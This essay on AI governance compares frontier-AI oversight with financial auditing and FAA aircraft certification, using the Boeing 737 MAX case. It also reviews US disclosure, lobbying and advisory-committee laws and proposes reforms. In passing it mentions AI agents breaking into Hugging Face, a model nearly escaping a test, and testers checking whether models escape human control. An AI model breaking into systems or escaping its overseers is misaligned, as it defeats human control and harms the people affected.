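In one way, AI auditing is closer to credit rating than to company auditing, the comparison its supporters usually make. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow rules that accountants agreed on beforehand. For internal controls, companies generally use a published framework that auditors also know. A credit rater uses its own model to predict whether a borrower will default. An AI evaluator does much the same when judging whether a laboratory's safeguards are good enough. AI has no rulebook to show which of two honest evaluators is wrong when they disagree, so a laboratory could choose the more lenient one without anyone lying.

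AI audits can begin before the standards are ready. Modern financial auditing developed in the nineteenth century, when foreign investors were financing American railways, and most of today's accounting standards came much later. Auditors learned what the rules needed to cover partly by doing audits. Early AI auditors could do the same if they limited what they certified. Even without agreement on how much risk is too much, they can check whether a laboratory ran the tests it described, whether it left out bad results, and whether its staff can switch off a safeguard without anyone noticing.

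Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so readers know how much an auditor has checked. Today's best work reaches the lowest level, at which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. They think the top two levels, which would be much better at catching a company that was hiding something, are not yet feasible. They also want a body like the PCAOB to accredit the auditors and the government to approve that body's standards.

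Even with all this in place, people would probably take a clean report to mean more than it does. Accountants call this the "expectations gap". The public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no serious errors. The gap would be wider under the accord because it lets each laboratory decide what its controls are meant to achieve.

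## How does aviation handle manufacturers that check their own aircraft?

A public company hires an outside firm to audit its accounts, but an aircraft manufacturer can pay its own employees to check its designs and finished aircraft on the government's behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and made this arrangement notorious. American airlines have also become much safer over the past few decades, partly through other programmes that companies and regulators run together. Both the crashes and the safety gains matter for AI because Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in June 2026 that governments regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft.

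### Three certificates

A new airliner needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The type certificate covers the design, the production certificate covers the factory's ability to build that design reliably, and the airworthiness certificate covers a single finished aircraft. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that a manufacturer can amend an old type certificate for a new version of the same aircraft, and generally has to show only that the changes meet current rules. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and has amended its certificate about a dozen times. When a new feature fits no existing rule, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it.

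In 2021 the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff and $260 million a year to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40 people. Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers and the FAA has about 400 who work on certification, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. With so few staff, the FAA relies on private inspectors, as federal officials have since the 1920s. The FAA argues that delegation multiplies the expertise it can apply, and denies that it has ever let companies "police themselves".

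For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to check aircraft on its behalf, and these engineers reported to FAA specialists. In 2005 it adopted Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in which the company runs a unit with powers delegated by the FAA. The company chose and managed the unit's members, who dealt with the FAA mostly through the unit's managers. Legally they represent the FAA while they do this work, and the FAA can overrule them or take back the power at any time. But their pay and promotion depended on the company that was waiting for their approval.

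### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012. Its larger engines sat further forward than those on earlier 737s and affected how the nose pitched up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle of the airflow. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed it down, then again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

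Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, after test flights had begun. That September the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing's unit, and the agency approved the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault in about four seconds, although its test pilots took more than ten in a simulator, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157.

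The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA officials first received the full details of how MCAS worked in January 2019, after the first crash. Boeing had discovered in August 2017 that some aircraft lacked a cockpit warning of a faulty sensor. It never formally told the FAA or the airlines, though it mentioned the problem in revised certification documents. Prosecutors later charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The deception had kept a description of the system out of pilots' manuals. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the charge, less than a tenth of it as a criminal penalty. A jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot charged.

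In 2016, after the FAA found evidence that Boeing's designated staff had worked under pressure for years, Boeing surveyed them. Almost 40 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 25 per cent had felt it from outside their direct chain of command. Seven internal Boeing audits in 2018 and 2019 found no breach of the FAA's rules on pressure, but the FAA opened formal action against the company in five cases. Boeing's clean audits were therefore poor evidence that its staff felt free to object.

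Delegation does not explain everything that went wrong. House investigators found that FAA managers overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, nearly 27 times the agency's limit, and that without a software fix the fleet would have about 15 crashes over its lifetime. The FAA judged that a new emergency procedure for pilots would make the aircraft safe enough until Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came about three months later, and China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

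Investigators disagreed about how much to blame delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary called it appropriate and effective, provided that the designated staff were completely independent. The committee also thought that requiring a new type certificate would not have produced a safer aircraft. The inspector general doubted that even a reformed Boeing unit could be independent enough. Delegation did its clearest harm to the flow of information. The engineers who knew how MCAS had changed worked for Boeing, and FAA officials who might have objected didn't know to ask about the changes.

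### The 2018 law and the 2020 reform

Industry had long wanted more delegation. At a House hearing before the 2018 law, a Boeing vice president thanked the FAA for delegating more, and an executive from the aircraft maker Textron urged it to use its delegation power fully, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. Unions representing FAA employees had warned in 2015 that the agency lacked the resources to supervise a larger programme. President Trump signed the law 24 days before the Lion Air crash. It required the FAA to set targets for faster certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

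This law can't have caused the crashes, because the FAA had already certified the MAX. Industry also made a reasonable public argument that delegating routine checks would free scarce officials to examine new hazards. But that works only if officials do examine them, and they delegated the review of MCAS, a new feature, too.

Congress repealed the streamlining targets in December 2020 and changed how delegation works:

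- The FAA must approve each person a company nominates to its unit.
- Supervisors at makers of large aircraft may not harass or threaten members of the unit, or give them other work that interferes with their duties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical details of a design, including anything they discover later, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.
- The FAA may not delegate certain safety assessments until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react.
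- The FAA may not reward its staff for meeting certification deadlines.

The last rule is the opposite of the practice in drug regulation, where the FDA negotiates review deadlines with companies. The fine is small for Boeing, which suffered far more from the 20-month grounding of the MAX.

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's powers

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, killing no one. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for repairs and left out four bolts when they put it back. In 2019 the FAA had taken over from Boeing the job of issuing every new MAX's airworthiness certificate, so a government inspector had approved this aircraft, but by then the interior wall hid the place where the bolts should have been. An inspector watching the repair might have caught the mistake.

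FAA officials had tried in August 2023 to give Boeing back the authority to sign airworthiness certificates. The inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so, that problems with 737s were increasing, and that the case for the 787 was based on three inspections, View from the Wing reported. After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month.

The next attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After their findings had been similar for eight months, the FAA let Boeing issue all of the certificates from 20 July (FAA, 2026). The agency also raised the production limit to 42 a month and later backed an increase to 47, according to Shepardson (2026) in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*.

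Alternating weeks let the FAA compare its inspections with Boeing's, though Boeing knew about the comparison, and similar findings can't reveal a fault that both sets of inspectors missed. The FAA has been slower to trust Boeing with new designs. It approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, having performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and pilots' reactions, according to its statement on the aircraft. An AI regulator could copy the trial by having its own staff and licensed private evaluators test the same models, then comparing the results before relying on the private evaluators.

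### Advice in public and reports in confidence

The FAA also takes advice from industry in ways that leave the agency more room to disagree. Since 1991 its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee has brought airlines, manufacturers, unions and passenger groups together to recommend rules. Federal law requires committees like this to give notice of their meetings and normally to hold them in public. The committee's record is mixed, and it recommended ODA in 1998.

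The FAA's work on fuel tanks shows why a regulator needs its own engineers. In 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off New York, killing 230 people, and accident investigators urged the FAA to consider filling tanks with inert gas so that fuel vapour could not ignite. Working groups of the advisory committee reported in 1998 and 2001 that this would cost too much. FAA engineers then developed a simpler and lighter system, and in 2008 the agency made reducing the danger compulsory for many airliners. The committee members may have been sincere about the cost, but the FAA could test their claim only because its own engineers could build an alternative.

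Confidential reporting began after another accident, in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone, took over the reports.

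NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports before sharing what it learns. The FAA normally waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, but not if the case involves a crime or an accident. The programme receives about 100,000 reports a year. Airlines and repair stations must separately report serious faults to the FAA.

The state frontier AI laws provide only for compulsory reporting. In Illinois, the reports go to the Attorney General, among others, who can sue the company. That is reasonable for serious accidents, but it gives an engineer little reason to volunteer that a model nearly escaped a test. A confidential channel would need a host that engineers trusted. CAISI has no power to fine anyone, but its informal reporting to the White House might deter staff at a company out of favour there from coming forward.

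### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 per cent in ten years. Regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal. Its members studied past crashes, estimated how much risk each possible remedy would remove, and agreed on which to adopt. An early priority was equipment that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground. The FAA also made this equipment compulsory.

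The FAA calculated that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credited the team's work along with newer aircraft, regulation and other measures, so the effect of cooperation alone is unknown. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one accident can shift the rate, and a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period ended. But American airlines then went almost 16 years without another major fatal crash, which is hard to attribute to luck.

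That run ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come too close there more than 15,000 times over about three years before the crash. Officials had access to the data but did not act on it in time. Cooperation can also become too friendly. Elias recounts that Senate committee staff reported in 2020 that at least one airline had improperly influenced FAA officials to get favourable treatment on compliance and voluntary reports.

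Airlines had a strong reason to share safety data, because a crash at one makes passengers afraid to fly with any. Serious AI accidents could hurt the whole AI industry in the same way, but developers also compete on the abilities that create the danger, and a frank account of a near miss may reveal how a new model works. A joint AI safety team would also need protection from antitrust claims, which the companies in the White House accord already face.

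### An investigator that doesn't write the rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't issue rules or fines. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, because an agency that certified an aircraft or wrote the rules for flying it may have contributed to the accident. The FAA must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them. In its report on the door plug, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision and criticised the FAA's oversight.

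Manufacturers take part in these investigations because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The board lets their engineers help establish the facts, but excludes them from its deliberations on the cause. In 2024, Boeing gave journalists information about the door-plug investigation without permission, and the board cut off the company's access to investigative material. Courts can't use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes people more willing to talk to investigators. Families can still sue, but their lawyers have to prove the case separately.

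The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for violations of the law, and the European Commission reportedly plans investigations of the same kind. No American agency has a standing duty to find out why accidents like the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face happen and to publish its findings, including any mistakes by CAISI or other officials who had examined the model.

### Amodei's aircraft analogy

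Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June alongside Anthropic's legislative framework, argued that frontier AI had become like cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies make them badly.

| Feature of aviation | Amodei's June essay |
|---|---|
| Approval before use | Compulsory tests for models above a computing threshold |
| Power to ground an approved aircraft | Government could block or reverse a release |
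| Manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking | No, a government agency or authorised private evaluators would do it |
| Compulsory reports of serious faults | Yes, for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research |
| Confidential reports of mistakes | Absent |
| Joint safety team | Absent |
| Separate accident investigator | Absent |
| Numerical limit on risk | "High standards of safety", with no figure |

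Amodei's proposal includes the FAA's power to approve and withdraw products, and it is stricter than the FAA on testing because outsiders would do it. He also asks for safeguards against political favouritism, which is sensible after the administration's treatment of Anthropic. But he leaves out the institutions that help the aviation industry learn from mistakes, and AI needs them more than aircraft do. The FAA could estimate the MAX's danger after one crash because it had data on flight hours and a limit to compare them with. Nobody has comparable figures for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, so near misses may be the best evidence available before a disaster.

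The June essay also gives little detail on how testers would find out what a developer knows, and regulators' inability to do this was the central failure with MCAS. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing evaluators with the same access as employees and risk assessments that cover a company's internal training and use of models as well as their release. Such evaluators would be better placed than FAA officials were in 2016, provided the developer could not choose or dismiss them.

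Amodei also wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require. He can fairly argue that a company acting alone falls behind its rivals while it waits. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the new proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

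An AI regulator modelled on the FAA would quickly face the FAA's staffing problem. CAISI's $10 million budget is about one twenty-sixth of what the FAA's certification service had, and officials short of testers would be tempted to hand the work to developers' own employees. Amodei proposes authorising private evaluators instead, which avoids that, but the government would still need enough experts to catch a bad evaluator. He also warns that under fixed lists of requirements, most of the work may go into rules that turn out to matter little. The FAA's special conditions offer one way around this, because they let officials write criteria for a new feature without waiting for a new general rule, but AI regulators would have to write them for almost every frontier model.

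Amodei expects the comparison with aircraft to stop holding at some point. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, and would then need tougher controls than aircraft do. He does not say what evidence would show that this point had arrived, although he already wants testers to look for dangers that include a model escaping human control.

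## Which laws apply to AI companies' advice now, and what would close the gaps?

AI companies advise officials under general laws on committees, rulemaking, lobbying, conflicts of interest and public records, whereas drug companies, banks and aircraft makers advise their regulators under statutes that Congress wrote for their industries. The general laws let officials and companies work out the August framework, the September accord and Anthropic's October bill mostly in private.

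| Law | What it covers | How AI companies' advice can escape it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Groups of outsiders that advise officials | Officials consult companies separately | Published summaries of meetings |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Binding rules made by agencies | Presidential orders and voluntary frameworks fall outside it | Public comment on the unclassified text |
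| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Spending, subjects and lobbyists' names | Companies need not file their draft text | Published drafts that name their authors |
| Conflict-of-interest law | Officials with a financial stake | The White House can waive it | Outside approval of waivers |
| Freedom of Information Act | Agency records, on request | Exemptions for secrets, and no coverage of Congress | Automatic publication, with a classified annex |
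| Private nondelegation doctrine | Private bodies using government power | Voluntary standards use no government power | Approval by an agency with enough expertise to refuse |

### Meetings that don't count as a committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers any group, whatever its name, that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. The group must file a charter, announce its meetings, normally hold them in public and keep minutes. Its members must represent a fair balance of views.

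The exceptions are wide. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) excludes meetings where officials want individual advice rather than a collective recommendation, and meetings where an agency explains its views to companies or helps them write their own guidance. The August framework fits these exceptions well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each comment on the draft without forming a committee, and officials who later went through the finished text with a larger group were explaining their own views. The six companies in the September accord fall under another exception, for groups that private bodies create and the government doesn't manage.

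The leading precedent comes from lawsuits over the energy policy group that President George W. Bush set up in 2001 under Vice President Dick Cheney. Bush appointed only federal officials to the group, but Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club sued for its papers, alleging that energy executives had taken part as if they were members. They relied on a 1993 ruling about President Clinton's health care task force, in which the federal appeals court in Washington said that an outsider who participated regularly might be a member in practice.

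In *In re Cheney* (2005), the D.C. Circuit decided that an outsider belongs to such a group only with a vote or, if the group works by consensus, a veto. The judges accepted that an outsider without either might still change the group's conclusions, but compared this influence to that of a senator's aide. They read the law narrowly because they thought the president must be free to seek advice in confidence. They also said the president can either appoint outsiders and accept openness, or appoint only officials and keep the group's discussions private.

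Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which consists of four officials, fits the second option. It can consult AI companies in private as long as none of them gets a vote. A company that persuades the officials to adopt its draft doesn't need a vote, so the test in *Cheney* doesn't cover this kind of influence.

One remedy is to publish summaries of closed meetings. Since 1993 an executive order has required the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules to disclose its meetings with outsiders about those rules. A similar order for AI could require officials to record who attended each meeting with a developer, which text they discussed and what changes the company requested. The president could issue it without Congress, which would avoid the constitutional problem in *Cheney*, though a later president could withdraw it.

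Companies might respond by saying less or by making phone calls. The risk that they say less is manageable, because a summary can list a company's requests about a rule without revealing what it said about its models, as the FDA's minutes of fee negotiations do. Phone calls are harder to address, because no order is likely to make a president log calls like those that preceded the cancelled signing in May. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public generally can't request a president's records until five years after the president leaves office.

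A balanced advisory committee would be a stronger remedy, and the law already allows such committees to meet in private on classified matters. But before creating one on its own initiative, an agency must show in writing that the committee is essential and that the information is not available elsewhere, whereas it can call three companies without any paperwork. A balanced committee would also be hard to fill, because some experts on frontier models work for the companies or receive funding from them. The FDA's experience suggests a compromise, which is to admit experts with ties to several developers but not those tied to just one.

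### Frameworks without public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone and respond to the important ones. It exempts nonbinding policy statements, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Act. Trump could therefore sign the June order without asking for comments, and agencies could treat the resulting framework as voluntary.

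Courts sometimes disregard a policy's label if officials treat the policy as binding in practice. A challenger could cite two events from June. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), on 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Later that month OpenAI agreed, at the government's request and without any public order, to limit its next models to partners that officials had vetted. Protect Democracy is an advocacy group that is suing the government, but its account fits other reports.

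A lawsuit would still face two obstacles. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its public comment provisions. And the developers with the clearest right to sue over the framework are the ones officials consulted about it, while members of the public would struggle to show the direct injury that federal courts require.

Congress could close this gap by requiring public comment on any framework under which the government reviews models before release, even if taking part is voluntary. The FDA already takes comments on drafts of its important guidance, although the guidance binds neither the agency nor the companies. The tests of AI models' hacking abilities could stay in a classified annex.

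The main objection is delay. Rulemakings often take a year or more, and Mythos went from unknown to a national concern in weeks. But the June order allowed 60 days, and the final framework was seven pages. Officials could have spent 20 days drafting it, 20 taking comments and 20 revising. Businesses would probably have sent the best-prepared comments, as they do in other rulemakings, but critics could have read and answered them.

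### Lobbying reports leave out the draft

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms and companies with their own lobbyists to report every three months on their spending, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the parts of government they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met, say what they asked for or file the text they supplied. Someone reading Anthropic's reports could learn that it lobbied Congress on AI safety, but not that its draft bill would require proof of imminent harm before the government could block a model.

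Two definitions in the Act widen the gap. A lobbyist is someone who spends at least 20 per cent of their time for a client on lobbying over a three-month period, which excludes nearly all chief executives. So Zuckerberg's conversation with the Speaker at a state dinner would not make him a lobbyist. The Act's definition of a "lobbying contact" also excludes written answers to an official's request for specific information. Anthropic said policymakers had asked what its ideas would look like as a bill, so it could argue that sending the draft was not a lobbying contact.

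The usual remedy is a "legislative footprint", a public record of who tried to influence a bill while officials were writing it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, suggested one in its 2010 principles on lobbying. Germany has gone further by requiring lobbyists, since 2024, to upload their main written statements on specific proposals to its register. A register of this kind let the public read an industry paper attacking a draft of the EU's AI Code.

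Congress could require frontier AI developers to publish any bill text within a few days of giving it to an official, and require bill sponsors to list the outside text they used. The First Amendment is probably not a serious obstacle, because the Supreme Court upheld lobbying disclosure in 1954 and companies could still write whatever they liked. The requirement for sponsors is harder to enforce, because the Constitution largely shields members of Congress from lawsuits over legislative work. The House and Senate would have to adopt that requirement as their own rule and enforce it themselves.

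Companies could also give advice orally or pass their text through a trade association. Requiring the association to name whoever wrote the text would deal with the problem of text passed through it. Readers can also learn little about who wrote the crucial exemption from a footprint that lists 200 contributors. Publishing the drafts is more useful because anyone can compare them with the bill, as reporters did with Citigroup's.

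### Advisers who own AI investments

A federal criminal statute bars officials from working on specific government matters that affect their own finances. It does not apply to the president or vice president, but it does cover "special government employees", outsiders who serve for up to 130 days a year and may keep their private jobs. The official who appoints an adviser can waive the ban after finding that the adviser's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their integrity.

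David Sacks, a venture capital investor, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee. The White House gave him conflict-of-interest waivers for both subjects. That November the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments in his and his firm's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied profiting from his post, and the White House pointed to large holdings he had sold. The count does not show how much he stood to gain, and almost any software company now has some tie to AI. But the government's finding that his remaining interests were too small to matter came from lawyers who worked for the president he advised.

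Congress could require the independent Office of Government Ethics to approve such waivers, not just advise on them, and publish each one before the adviser starts work. A waiver could also name the decisions the adviser must avoid. For instance, an adviser whose fund held a large stake in one laboratory could help write a national AI strategy but not decide whether to restrict a rival's model.

Stricter rules would keep some knowledgeable people out of government. Venture investors can't quickly sell shares in private companies, and a forced sale might cost them millions. That is a fair reason to allow waivers, but it doesn't explain why the adviser's own side should grant them.

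Reports disagree about whether Sacks was still an adviser when he phoned Trump about the order in May. If he was not, the conflict-of-interest statute did not apply to the call. Some former officials are barred from lobbying their old colleagues for a year, but only on someone else's behalf, so a former adviser can still phone the president to give a personal opinion.

### What the Freedom of Information Act can reach

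Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information easier to use by ruling that an agency need not show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Act does not cover Congress, private companies or the president's closest advisers, so nobody could have used it to get Anthropic's draft bill from the congressional offices that had it.

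On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy requested the pre-release review framework from four federal bodies, and on 1 September it sued. The government's full answer came on 30 October, 84 days after the request. As Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) explains, officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and refused to release any part of them. They described the records in an index:

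- The seven-page framework, dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft executive order from 24 May, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI laboratories, 46 pages in all, naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model.

The government claimed the framework was exempt for three reasons. The first was national security, an exemption that covers only properly classified information. But The Next Web had reported in August that only the tests and thresholds were classified. Officials may classify a document after someone requests it, but only under tight conditions. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, everyone who went through it with officials that day should have held a security clearance.

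The second reason was a 2015 law that protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government. The law could plausibly cover messages from a laboratory about its customers, but it is harder to see how it covers a review procedure that the government wrote itself. The third reason was the privilege for internal deliberations and advice. Courts have generally not let agencies use this privilege to hide the final policies they apply, and the government had already shown the review procedure to companies with their own interests in it. Both claims look weak, although judges usually defer to the government on national security.

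Protect Democracy may therefore win part of its case, but the court might not rule until several more models have been through the review. Congress could avoid such lawsuits by requiring the government to publish any such framework on the day it takes effect, with secret material in an annex that a judge could inspect. The existing exemption for business secrets would still protect the companies' own documents, so officials would have less reason to fear that companies would hold back information.

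### When private standards bind other people

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that the law gave some companies power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

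The most recent Supreme Court ruling on private delegation, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set what telephone companies must pay. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company only makes recommendations. Venable (2025) notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted whether the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation. The majority kept the rule but made it easy to satisfy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Court considered it enough that a private proposal "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

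The September accord raises no problem under this doctrine, because the six companies' standards bind nobody else. But if Congress ordered every frontier developer to follow those standards, six companies would be regulating their competitors, much as the coal producers did, and a court would probably strike the law down. The law would probably survive if the standards took effect only after the Commerce Department approved them, even if the department approved everything it received.

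So the doctrine ensures that an official signs off on a standard, but not that anyone has examined it. To make sure someone does, Congress would have to fund staff who can test proposed standards and require the department to publish its reasons for accepting them. Companies could fairly object that this would slow down standards in a field where tests become outdated within months. A deadline would help, as long as proposals failed when officials missed it, because automatic approval would again let companies set the standards.

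The law on enforcement is less settled. The Fifth Circuit (2026) reconsidered a law that lets a private corporation regulate horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. It concluded that *Consumers' Research* did not change its analysis and held the corporation's enforcement powers unconstitutional (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit*, 2026). Oklahoma has asked the Supreme Court to consider the same law, and the Department of Justice responded to its petition in August (*Brief for the Federal Respondents*, 2026). Until the Court settles the matter, a private AI regulator with the power to punish developers would be at legal risk. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers face less legal risk because they refer a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides what to do.

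### Critics with a seat, and citizens by lot

Disclosure helps only if somebody has the time and knowledge to use it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which adds a public interest group to the relationship between regulator and industry. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to go to court. Officials and companies would find it harder to make a quiet deal because an opponent would be present.

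Industry could capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the position, so that they could replace one that had become too friendly with industry. A group may also depend on industry for its funds, as with the FDA's patient representatives. California's utility regulator has a better model, which requires utilities to pay the costs of consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to a decision, so a group's income does not depend on pleasing a utility.

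An AI advocate's office with ten specialists at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or $600,000 per developer if five developers split it. Its staff would need security clearances. Officials already share the classified threshold with developers, and a cleared advocate has less reason than a developer to misuse it, which may ease worries about leaks. The government could still appoint an advocate unlikely to challenge it, so Congress might let a panel of state attorneys general choose instead.

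Citizens' panels instead bring in people with no professional stake. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. Laboratories, researchers and the public would submit candidate "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow, and the council would choose three. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to offer a model trained on one of them.

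Frazier warns that such exercises can become token participation. Companies might also frame the options that council members choose among, since AI experts from industry and government would compile the training materials and the laboratories would submit some of the candidates. Letting critics write part of the training materials would reduce that danger. Frazier's council would set standards only for government purchases, where the government is entitled to be selective, so it avoids the question of whether 100 unelected people should bind everyone else.

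A panel would be poor at setting a hacking threshold but could help choose trusted partners. A&O Shearman pointed out that the June order gave no criteria for selecting them. Whether hospitals, banks or water companies should be first to use a powerful tool for finding security holes is largely a question of priorities, and citizens could discuss it without seeing secrets.

### Public testers and private regulators

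Every remedy so far assumes that officials can judge what companies tell them. The American testing office has a small budget and little protection from the White House. Congress could give it several years' funding at a time, a statutory right to see models and a duty to publish its findings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies currently have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

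*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government must do the first independent testing because a private market for it does not yet exist. Approved private firms could take over gradually, while officials kept the power to step in. One objection is that government salaries can't compete with those at AI labs, but the experience of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a well-funded public office can still recruit capable people. A secure budget would not stop a president from dismissing the office's director, but requiring the office to publish its findings would make it easier to notice if they became softer afterwards.

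Another approach relies more on private firms. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments now lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, and that when they leave the details to industry standards bodies, people who don't answer to voters make political choices. It argues that making those bodies more open would not solve the second problem. Engineers could write safety standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment by an algorithm.

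Their solution, "regulatory markets", works in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and may switch to another.
4. The government audits the regulators and can take away their licences.

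A private regulator would do more than an evaluator who tests a model. It could write requirements, monitor a company continuously, build tools to do so, and collect fines if the government authorised it to. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might use machine learning to search the vehicles' data for risky behaviour. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because each must meet the same public targets.

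Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would choose its own regulator under this plan. He and Gillian Hadfield first released the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so he did not design it for the company. The article's criticism of industry-written standards also goes against the interests of large developers.

Competition would keep regulators honest only if the government could measure the outcomes. Fraudulent payments, like loan defaults, are common enough for officials to notice a lenient regulator quickly. Some features of AI models are almost as easy to measure. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5 per cent of a set it should answer. But officials can't wait for several catastrophes to find out which regulator was too lenient. With only about five customers,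 a regulator of frontier models would also have a strong reason to please each one, as the credit rating agencies did.

The plan therefore suits frequent, measurable harms better than the rare disasters that frontier laws mainly address. Its private fines could also conflict with the Fifth Circuit's ruling unless an agency reviewed each one. For catastrophic risks, licensed evaluators who report to a public office with its own testers would be safer, legally and practically.

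### What officials could release from the August framework

The framework is a good test of these remedies because its defenders have a real security concern. Examining its likely contents one at a time shows how much of the framework that concern covers.

| Part of the record | Would publication help an attacker? | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests and the score that triggers review | Yes | Keep them classified, but show them to a cleared advocate and to Congress |
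| Definition of a covered model, apart from the score | No | Publish it |
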